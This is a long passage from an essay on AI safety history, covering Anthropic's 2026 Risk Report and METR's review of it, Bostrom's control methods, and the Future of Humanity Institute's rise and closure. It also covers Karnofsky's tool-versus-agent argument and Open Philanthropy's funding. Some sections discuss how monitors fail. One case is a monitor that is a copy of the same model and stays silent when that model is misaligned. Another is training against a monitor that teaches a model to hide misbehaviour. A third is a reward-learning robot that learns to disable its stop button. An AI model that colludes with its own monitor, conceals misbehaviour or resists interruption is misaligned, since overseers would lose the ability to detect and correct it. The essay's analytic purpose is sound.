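Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, suggests that the company did not rely mainly on either of Bostrom's approaches. The report gives separate grounds for its conclusion. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it considers severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to discover very unlikely. It also expects its safeguards to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For undiscovered misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely".

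In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the report's overall conclusion was probably right. They judged the risk of catastrophic harm low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

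A model's limited capability is not capability control in Bostrom's sense, because nobody imposed the limit. The limit also disappears as models improve. In 2025, Shah and colleagues described a safety case based on limited capability, in which developers show that a system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought it suited the models of the time but warned that it might soon stop applying. Eighteen months later, it was still the best argument available to METR's reviewers, even though the company's progress was speeding up.

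In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that extra money would probably do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They blame recent incidents partly on companies that neglected known security methods, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in it. This seems to reverse Bostrom's ranking, but the two judgements concern different systems. In Kapoor and Narayanan's view, the agents in those incidents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Better security works well against agents like that. The two views conflict only over whether AI will ever be able to defeat any controls people can build, and the 2026 incidents can't settle that.

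### Whether the two groups overlap

Many of these measures belong to both groups, so some readers doubt that the distinction is worth keeping. Training a model to refuse questions about biological weapons changes its motives and leaves its knowledge intact, but to the person asking, the model has become less capable. Reward tokens work as an incentive only if the AI wants them. A model's willingness to be switched off makes an off switch effective. An oracle combines confinement in a box with a modest goal.

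The two approaches overlap, and Bostrom expected engineers to combine them. The distinction is still useful for asking whether a safeguard would work even if the AI wanted to defeat it. Withholding a network connection might work, but trained refusals would not, because they consist of the motives that are in doubt. Removing knowledge of biological weapons would work if the knowledge were really gone, but not if the model had only learned to hide it. Shah and colleagues ask much the same question when they require system-level measures to limit the damage from a model whose training has failed.

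A motive safeguard and a capability safeguard give less protection together if both depend on the same motives. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and a separate monitor would miss a dangerous action by a misaligned model 10 per cent of the time. The chance that both safeguards fail is 0.5 per cent. If the monitor is instead another copy of the same model, and stays silent whenever the model is misaligned, the chance is 5 per cent, even though the company nominally still has both safeguards.

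Developers can also create this dependence by accident. If a monitor catches a model misbehaving, they may be tempted to train the model until the monitor stops raising alarms. Shah and colleagues warn that this may teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The developers could no longer use the monitor to tell which had happened, because the alarms would stop in either case.

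## How the institute worked, spread its ideas and closed

FHI produced much of the early research on containing an AI or shaping its motives. The institute had only about 40 staff at its largest, just before the pandemic. It reached a much bigger field because it tried to start work that others would continue, and because many of its researchers moved to AI companies, governments and new institutes.

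### From neglected question to new field

Sandberg describes a cycle that FHI tried to repeat with each subject. The researchers looked for an important question that few people were studying and tried to show that careful work could lead to useful conclusions about it. If it could, they named the main concepts, suggested what to study next and brought in people from other fields. Once enough outsiders had taken up the subject, FHI moved on to another.

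In 2016 the institute listed on its website the criteria it used to choose questions. The answer had to be critically important for humanity's future, other researchers had to be neglecting the question, and FHI had to have some idea of how to find an answer or at least a new insight.

FHI often used simple models to show that a subject could be studied. One example is the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described in 2016. Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a virus more infectious and could publish the method. All of them mean well, but each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The chance is lower if they all rely on the same evidence, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.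 The three philosophers concluded that people in this position should give weight to others' decisions to hold back or, better, set up institutions that can decide for everyone.

FHI usually held a workshop next. In 2007 it held one on whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, and the following year Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for the technology. The field stayed small, and many of the same people met again in Oxford in 2023. According to Sandberg, many of the more speculative ideas of 2007 had become practical by then.

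FHI also started research that had little to do with catastrophe. A programme on future technology that began in 2011 led to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg says the figure is widely cited and misunderstood. Frey and Osborne's research continued in a separate programme at the Oxford Martin School, the part of the university created by James Martin's gift.

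Bostrom tried to protect his staff from the usual academic duties. Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that nobody had to teach and that the pressure to publish in journals fell over the years. Most meetings were for discussing ideas, and very few were for planning. Because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them. This let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates. The turnover also helped spread FHI's ideas, because most hires soon went to work elsewhere.

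Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of the research was of low quality and might even have been harmful. She objects to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate risks, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. In factory farming, for example, a few businesses make the profits while everyone shares the risk of new diseases from animals. FHI researchers usually replied that looking for such causes was reasonable but unlikely to bring a small institute quick results.

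This reply fits FHI's own tests for choosing a question, but those tests are biased towards problems on which a few people can make progress at a whiteboard. One misaligned machine is much easier to model than a whole society making bad decisions. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, later came closer to Cremer's approach in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the danger comes from competition throughout the economy and politics.

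### How FHI built a field around AI

FHI's method worked best on AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011, where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated. People who wanted to build general AI and people who feared it were therefore discussing the argument of *Superintelligence* three years before the book came out.

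In December 2012 FHI held a second Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford, alongside that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Participants in these meetings became the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, so FHI had helped bring together many of the people whose opinions it later measured. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The keynote speaker was Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

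#### From a report to a proof

Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Sandberg says that FHI's researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences partly in response. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical researchers on AI safety, spent years on the problem of an AI that resists being switched off. In a 2010 FHI report he considered how to make an AI indifferent to certain events, so that it would have no reason to prevent or cause them. In 2015 he, Yudkowsky and two colleagues presented a paper on "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it, at a workshop of a major AI conference. In 2016 he and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published *Safely interruptible agents*.

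The problem in that paper affects systems that learn from rewards. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each box it carries outside and 6 for each box it sorts indoors, but its operator has to stop half of the outdoor trips because of rain. An outdoor trip then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. It might also learn to disable the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. They proved that one common learning method already has this property, because it judges an action by the best next action available, not the one the robot actually took. Another common method needs only a small change to gain it.

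Bostrom's main worry was a machine that understands its off switch and has its own reasons to keep running. The proofs don't settle what such a machine would do, but they turned part of that worry into a mathematical problem that researchers could work on without accepting anything else in *Superintelligence*.

#### Training people and starting a governance team

As FHI grew, it had plenty of applicants, but many seemed too attached to one narrow topic. In 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. FHI also funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology and ran a summer programme for undergraduates.

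By then FHI had concluded that solving the technical problem would not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to develop and use AI safely. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program and published a research agenda for the field in 2018. The team, which grew into FHI's largest, worked on China's AI capabilities, the malicious use of AI, and a "windfall clause" to share the benefits of advanced AI widely.

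In 2021, FHI's AI governance team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administrators had imposed, although the move looks like the last step of FHI's cycle, in which an established field no longer needs the institute. FHI lost its largest team at a time when it couldn't freely hire replacements.

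### Sister institutes and alumni

FHI also helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, played a key part in setting it up and became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls the two institutes siblings that shared a core subject but developed separately. In 2016 FHI took part in another joint venture, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

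Other ideas spread online. In 2006 FHI helped to start Overcoming Bias, the blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2008. The blog gave rise to LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety has taken place.

Several former staff moved into influential positions elsewhere:

- Jan Leike helped to develop training on human feedback, the method that now shapes the behaviour of every major language model. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), notes that he later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.
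- Jason Matheny went to IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services, and started forecasting tournaments there. These led to research on "superforecasters", people who are unusually good at predicting events.
- Several junior researchers took temporary posts in government to advise on technology policy.

FHI deserves only part of the credit for what its alumni did later. Leike, for example, worked on feedback training with colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI after he had left FHI. The clearest examples of FHI's influence are projects that people began while there. Owain Evans and two research scholars helped create a test of whether language models give true answers, and AI developers still used the test in 2024. Katja Grace, Evans and others began the work that became AI Impacts, which collects expert opinion on the future of AI.

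### A survey of influence

Open Philanthropy, by then FHI's largest funder, tried to measure this kind of influence in late 2020. It surveyed people who worked on the long-run future of humanity or were interested in doing so, and received 217 responses. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists both FHI and Bostrom's works among the influences that scored highest across several measures. The others included the works of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

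To measure influence, Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to list anything in their lives that had increased the good they expected to do, and then to choose the four most important, which produced 867 choices. It then showed them 34 organisations, works and discussion groups and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. "Helped" was worth 3 points and "slightly hindered" minus 1, so anyone who gave both answers about FHI added their average, one point, to its total. Respondents also named the three items among the 34 that had helped them most.

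Every item received some points, and the highest-scoring had about 40 times as many as the lowest, but none had more than 10 per cent of the total. Only about 38 per cent of the 867 choices named a specific person or one of the listed items. Others were general, such as a supportive family or an open mind. FHI was therefore one of several strong influences. The high score for Bostrom's works, which Open Philanthropy counted separately from the institute, suggests that many people took up his ideas without working at FHI.

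The sample limits the conclusions these results can support. Open Philanthropy invited mostly people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good. Someone who read *Superintelligence*, found it unconvincing and chose another career was unlikely to be invited. Rose acknowledges that the data are mostly about success stories and that most of the recorded influences probably date from 2015 to 2018. FHI was growing quickly in those years, just after the book came out, so the results may not apply to earlier or later periods. The answers were also not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, and respondents had to guess how their lives would have gone otherwise.

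The survey is good evidence that FHI helped bring people into the field. It can't show how many people FHI put off, or whether the ideas that drew people in were correct.

### Why the institute closed

By the time of the survey, FHI was in serious trouble at Oxford. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but most of its researchers were no longer philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI could ignore this difference when it had only a few people, but as it grew, it needed the faculty's administrators for hiring, contracts, visitors and grants.

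FHI wanted all of this done quickly. One of its administrators invented a joke unit of work, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number FHI had needed to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg adds that senior appointments for people from other disciplines were nearly impossible to arrange.

The faculty had complaints of its own. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without completing risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These were small matters, but they gave FHI a reputation for being difficult.

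#### The freeze

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. Staff told Ough that the freeze came as a shock and that they believed it was meant to throttle their work. The faculty sometimes relaxed it after negotiation, but researchers whose contracts ran out were still hard to replace. Short contracts had let Bostrom experiment with new people, but under the freeze they caused the institute to shrink, even though much of a large grant from 2018 was still unspent.

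The dispute also affected projects outside AI. Kulveit had led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the plan included hiring software engineers from outside the university, and accepting the money proved too difficult. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff said the university reacted badly to this.

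There was also discontent inside FHI. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 and sent Bostrom a letter, which he shared with staff and some allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but told Ough that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

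By June 2022, when senior administrator Tanya Singh left, the institute had shrunk back to its 2017 size. Singh had sometimes worked 22 hours a day, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Later that year, cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, lost his fortune in a fraud scandal that also damaged the reputation of FHI and its allies.

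#### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted a document by Bostrom on Twitter. It contained an email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, and an apology. In the email he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He also used a racist slur to describe how most people would understand it. Émile Torres had found the email. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, but had become a critic. Bostrom published the email himself when he learned that it was about to come out.

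In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and completely repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair, and that he lacked the expertise to say whether genes contributed to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Some of Bostrom's staff disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague called it insensitive.

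Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. Staff asked about the institute's future, but the university would discuss it only with Bostrom, the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

A few months later, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

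#### Conflicting explanations

Bostrom blames the university for FHI's closure. In a statement that the Oxford Times quoted, he described a growing "pressure to conform" and then "a death by bureaucracy". He told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, when the faculty was adding rules to slow it down.

Sandberg also writes that the faculty gradually suffocated the institute, but he admits that FHI contributed to this. It invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

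Ó hÉigeartaigh puts more of the blame on FHI, writing that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the head of the faculty's administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the man monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure or told the right person. He thinks that Bostrom's stubbornness protected the institute's intellectual independence, but that Bostrom was just as stubborn about things that didn't affect the research.

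The university has said very little about the closure. In a public statement, it said that it regularly reviews how it organises research and decided to close FHI after such a review. Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who says that the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had played no part in the decision.

The order of events at least partly supports the university's position on the email. The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, and in the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone whom Oxford had consulted about FHI's position wrote that relations were already "highly dysfunctional" by then. But the suspension left FHI without its director for months when it badly needed a rescue plan. The email may have made a rescue less likely without being the reason for the closure.

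It is harder to judge whether the freeze was hostile, because almost every detailed account comes from FHI's side. The best comparison is with the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty and was still open when FHI closed. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship. Within four months of the closure, the university also announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty. The Global Priorities Institute's survival and the new lab suggest that the faculty could tolerate the subject but not the way FHI worked. Another participant in the online discussion defended Oxford, arguing that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism by publishing papers such as a proposal for a national institute for biological security.

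To resolve the institute's problems, FHI's leaders had considered appointing a chief executive to run it while Bostrom directed its research, joining one of the Oxford colleges, and moving to the Faculty of Physics. Some suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to Physics, but nobody has published evidence of it. The leaders could also have left the university, as GovAI had, but they valued the connection with Oxford, which had made unusual ideas more respectable. By the end, that connection also gave the faculty the power to close the institute.

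### Where the people and the work went

After FHI closed, most of its senior researchers carried on in the same field. The table gives their positions in 2024 or 2025, based on both of Ough's accounts.

| Researcher | Work at FHI | After FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Existential risk and ethics | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, then Forethought |
| Fin Moorhouse | Space governance and future generations | Forethought |
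| Anders Sandberg | The limits of technology and civilisation | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm |
| Stuart Armstrong | Technical AI safety | Co-founder of a start-up working on safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | Nanotechnology and AI services | AI governance and strategy |

Forethought, which produced the models of a software explosion and the analysis of AI-enabled coups, is probably the closest successor to FHI's work on the long-run effects of AI. It is an Oxford non-profit with no ties to the university, and it employs Will MacAskill, who founded the effective altruism movement with Ord. GovAI continues FHI's work on governance. No single successor covers FHI's whole range, from alien life to pandemics, though the Mimir Center gives Sandberg a similarly broad remit.

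In its last years FHI also began to study whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they were. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a method for checking existing systems against the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Ough reports that people now take the question more seriously than they did when FHI began studying it.

Bostrom was working on a book in the Alps when FHI closed, and told Ough that the end came as a relief. His website then listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy is his term for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he asked how people could find meaning if superintelligence went well and solved their practical problems. Some readers thought he had become more optimistic. He said his thinking had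 not fundamentally changed, but the good outcome now needed more attention than when he wrote *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom expected to write shorter works from then on, because he thought there might be little time left before general AI arrived. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that private companies build general AI under government regulation and let people and states around the world buy shares. This would spread the profits and some of the influence without the powerful global authority he had discussed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

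*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since ageing kills everyone. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence ends ageing. Building it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have without it. Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes superintelligence safer, and in many of his models the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

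The calculation deliberately leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom had counted them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), written before FHI existed, and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

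## How the book changed what philanthropists funded

*Astronomical Waste* was one of the essays that made Holden Karnofsky wary of people who worried about AI. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of it and whose other founders include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He thought the essay was typical of the people who first told him about the risks of AI. It reached an extraordinary conclusion in about five pages of simple logic, and he saw little sign that anyone had looked for practical obstacles. By 2016 he had nevertheless made AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy. He explained why, in unusual detail for a large funder, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016).

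### Silence as evidence

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007 from people who supported Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nobody had a good reason to assume it would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed the institute's work, and he gave this more weight than anything else he knew about the work. He assumed that any important topic has its experts, and that these experts had strong objections they had not bothered to publish.

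A 2010 post on GiveWell's blog supports Karnofsky's account. In it, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He did not think the institute was a good use of a donor's money.

Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but he could find no statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views. He also doubted that general AI would arrive in a "discrete jump". He thought specialised systems would probably improve first and might change the world so much that any safety theory written beforehand would be useless.

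He was more pessimistic than the institute in one respect. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence with a goal it considered safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. So he objected more to the institute's remedy than to its fears, and he thought he had a better remedy.

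### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike the route can ask for another. The software is not designed to get drivers to take a particular road, so deceiving them would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one instruction in a program. Both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives so the user can decide. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always write the instruction to display the action instead of the one to carry it out. He thought a sufficiently intelligent tool could then help people work out how to build a safe agent, if they still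 wanted one.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The new name emphasizes that Karnofsky's tool would still make plans. A tool would score the plan to eliminate a disease by killing the patients just as highly as an agent would. The tool's user can reject the plan, which is an advantage if it is as easy to check as a driving route. But if it has thousands of steps in unfamiliar biochemistry, the user may unknowingly approve something harmful.

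A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post raised a different problem, which was that in his experience tools turned into agents because people got tired of approving everything. To automate a job, he first wrote a program that answered a question. Once the answers were reliable, he let the program act on them with as little human input as possible.

His prediction has held up well. A language model only produces text, but companies have turned such models into agents by connecting them to software that carries out the commands they write. This takes so little work that a policy of building only tools would be hard to enforce. The distinction between tools and agents still matters for individual products, since an assistant that asks before deleting a file is safer than one that doesn't. Part of Karnofsky's idea also reappeared in Drexler's proposal for AI services.

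Karnofsky had lost confidence in the argument by 2016. After learning more about machine learning, he thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. His tool was also supposed to show its reasoning to the user, but deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers.

### The reaction to the book

Karnofsky had begun to change his mind before *Superintelligence* came out. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks, or were afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation in January 2014. That June, Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

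He skimmed the book before its release. He thought its message was very similar to what Yudkowsky's institute, by then called MIRI, had been saying for years without much success, though he found Bostrom clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book.

The book became a bestseller. Bill Gates endorsed it, and Elon Musk wrote: "Worth reading Superintelligence. We need to be super careful with AI." *AI*, a University of Oxford case study for a national assessment of university research in 2021, reports sales of over 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages. The university also claimed that the book had reached more than seven million people. Bostrom's TED talk had about 4.8 million views on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube, a total of about seven million, so most of these people watched a talk about the book and may never have read it.

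The reaction of AI researchers mattered more to Karnofsky than the book's sales. Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", meaning that people do not know how to give a machine objectives that match human values. Other researchers criticised the book, but Karnofsky did not find their criticisms compelling. None of these critics used his distinction between tools and agents, so that distinction was unlikely to be the unstated reason for their earlier silence. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

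In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation until it could send people there. After the conference, prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI safe and beneficial. Karnofsky noted that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*. But he had expected strong counterarguments to exist somewhere, and after the conference he concluded they did not.

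Little in the book was new to him, but the reaction to it showed him that he had been wrong about the experts.

### Good inference or deference

His reasoning can be put in numbers, though he did not do this himself. Suppose he was 80 per cent sure that experts had a strong objection, and that if they did, there was a one in five chance that a bestselling book would fail to bring it out. When none appeared, the probability that one existed would fall from 80 to 44 per cent. If the conference was an equally good test and also produced no strong objection, the probability would fall to 14 per cent.

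On this reading, Karnofsky reasoned as a careful person should. His explanation for the experts' silence implied that a famous book would provoke a rebuttal, and he gave up that explanation when no rebuttal came. He was also learning about the technology, so he did not rely only on other people's reactions.

The less flattering reading is that he joined a cascade, in which people adopt an opinion because they see others hold it, and each new supporter makes the opinion look better founded without adding evidence. Musk and Gates were not AI researchers. Russell was, but before the book came out he had already given the keynote at FHI's 2013 conference and joined the advisory board of CSER, the Cambridge institute that FHI had helped to start. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation completed in 2015, notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder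 of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, had co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. FHI also took part in the Puerto Rico conference.

Much of the evidence therefore came from the same small network, and the second step of the calculation, from 44 to 14 per cent, is too large. Researchers who thought the subject silly also had little reason to attend a conference about it or review the book, which is how Karnofsky had explained their silence in 2012.

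His advisers were not independent either. Karnofsky wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the three researchers he had consulted most, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He also disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI. He acknowledged the danger of relying too heavily on three relatively junior researchers, and described his changing social circle as a real but relatively minor influence.

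One passage in the 2015 investigation seems to treat opposite findings as support for the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the people who signed the open letter wanted more research on losing control of AI. It wrote that if they did, this was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and that if they did not, they had probably failed to engage with the question, which was also a reason for concern. Two opposite findings cannot both make a risk more likely. The passage makes better sense as a claim about funding, because a neglected problem may deserve more money even without new evidence that it is dangerous. Signers who had engaged with the argument and publicly rejected it would still have counted against the case.

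The favourable reading is more convincing on Karnofsky's question of whether experts had a good rebuttal he had not heard. If one existed, somebody would probably have published it once the book was famous. His evidence is much less informative about the size of the risk, and he did not claim otherwise. In 2016 he thought a globally catastrophic accident with AI was not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take.

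The charge of deference applies better to the lessons he drew. He resolved to worry less when recognised experts had not endorsed an argument, and to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention among effective altruists. He was still using a group's opinions as a shortcut, but the new group was smaller and its members read and funded one another. He also asked whether he had earlier rejected the subject to avoid associating with low-status people. It didn't feel that way to him, though he knew of no good way to check. If status did play a part, that would also help explain why he changed his mind after an Oxford professor and two famous businessmen had made the subject respectable.

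### Where the money went

Sandberg says that before 2016 FHI got 60 per cent of its money from the Oxford Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. These shares exclude the grants FHI's researchers won in 2015 for work on AI. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same few models of natural catastrophes. The work was useful, but Sandberg admits it was not a natural fit for the institute.

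The table lists the main sums for FHI and for AI risk more widely.

| Period | Source | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | FHI | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School, for work on future technology | FHI | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | FHI | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | FHI | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
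| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | FHI researchers | $1.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3 million |
| 2015–2020 | Open Philanthropy | All projects on AI risk | $114.8 million |

The field was small when Musk gave it $10 million. In 2015 FHI and MIRI each had an annual budget of about $1 million, so his gift would have kept both going for five years. The Future of Life Institute used the money for a research grant competition, which Open Philanthropy also helped fund. The $1.8 million for FHI came from the first round. Karnofsky had at first worried that the book's success and Musk's gift had solved the funding problem just as he came to believe in the cause.

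FHI also won €2 million from the European Research Council to study how people should make decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then became FHI's most important funder, with two grants totaling £14.9 million, about three and a half times what FHI had received from its three main sources in its first decade. Sandberg says the 2018 grant was based on the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. FHI never spent much of it, because of the faculty's slow hiring and the later freeze.

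The $114.8 million total for AI risk comes from Oxford's case study. It averages nearly $20 million a year, almost ten times the combined budgets of FHI and MIRI when Open Philanthropy started. The grant-maker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, told Oxford in 2020 that Bostrom's work had directly influenced its decisions. It said *Astronomical Waste* had been an important factor in its early interest in the long-run future, which by then received half its funding. Karnofsky had once distrusted the essay, but by 2016 he thought simple arguments with surprising conclusions deserved serious attention until somebody found a flaw.

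This record does not show what would have happened without the book. Karnofsky was already moving towards the cause in June 2014, and excitement about deep learning was growing anyway. The book probably made the funding come sooner, and it gave funders something they could recommend. In its investigation, Open Philanthropy told readers to start with *Superintelligence*, but said it did not endorse all of Bostrom's arguments.

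### A broader term than superintelligence

Open Philanthropy also changed the description of the problem. In May 2016 Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition left a lot to personal judgement, he added a more detailed one, under which any of the following would count:

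- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change;
- AI that could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or the work that earned over half of the world's wages, at a similar cost to people;
- surveillance, weapons or other technology built around AI that is itself the main cause of such a change.

A superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, but so would many less capable systems. Karnofsky imagined an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. It could speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did while being very bad at strategy and persuasion, two of the abilities that the machine in Bostrom's book uses to take over the world.

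The new term let Karnofsky make the case with fewer claims. To defend Bostrom's full scenario, a funder has to argue that AI capability could grow fast and that one system could dominate. Karnofsky didn't need to argue either. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, dropping two of them raises the chance that it holds from about one in three to about one in two. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's 2016 case for the cause, mentions a sudden jump in capability only as something that might make other dangers worse. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, which was enough for him to make the cause a priority. That estimate looks low compared with forecasts made in 2026.

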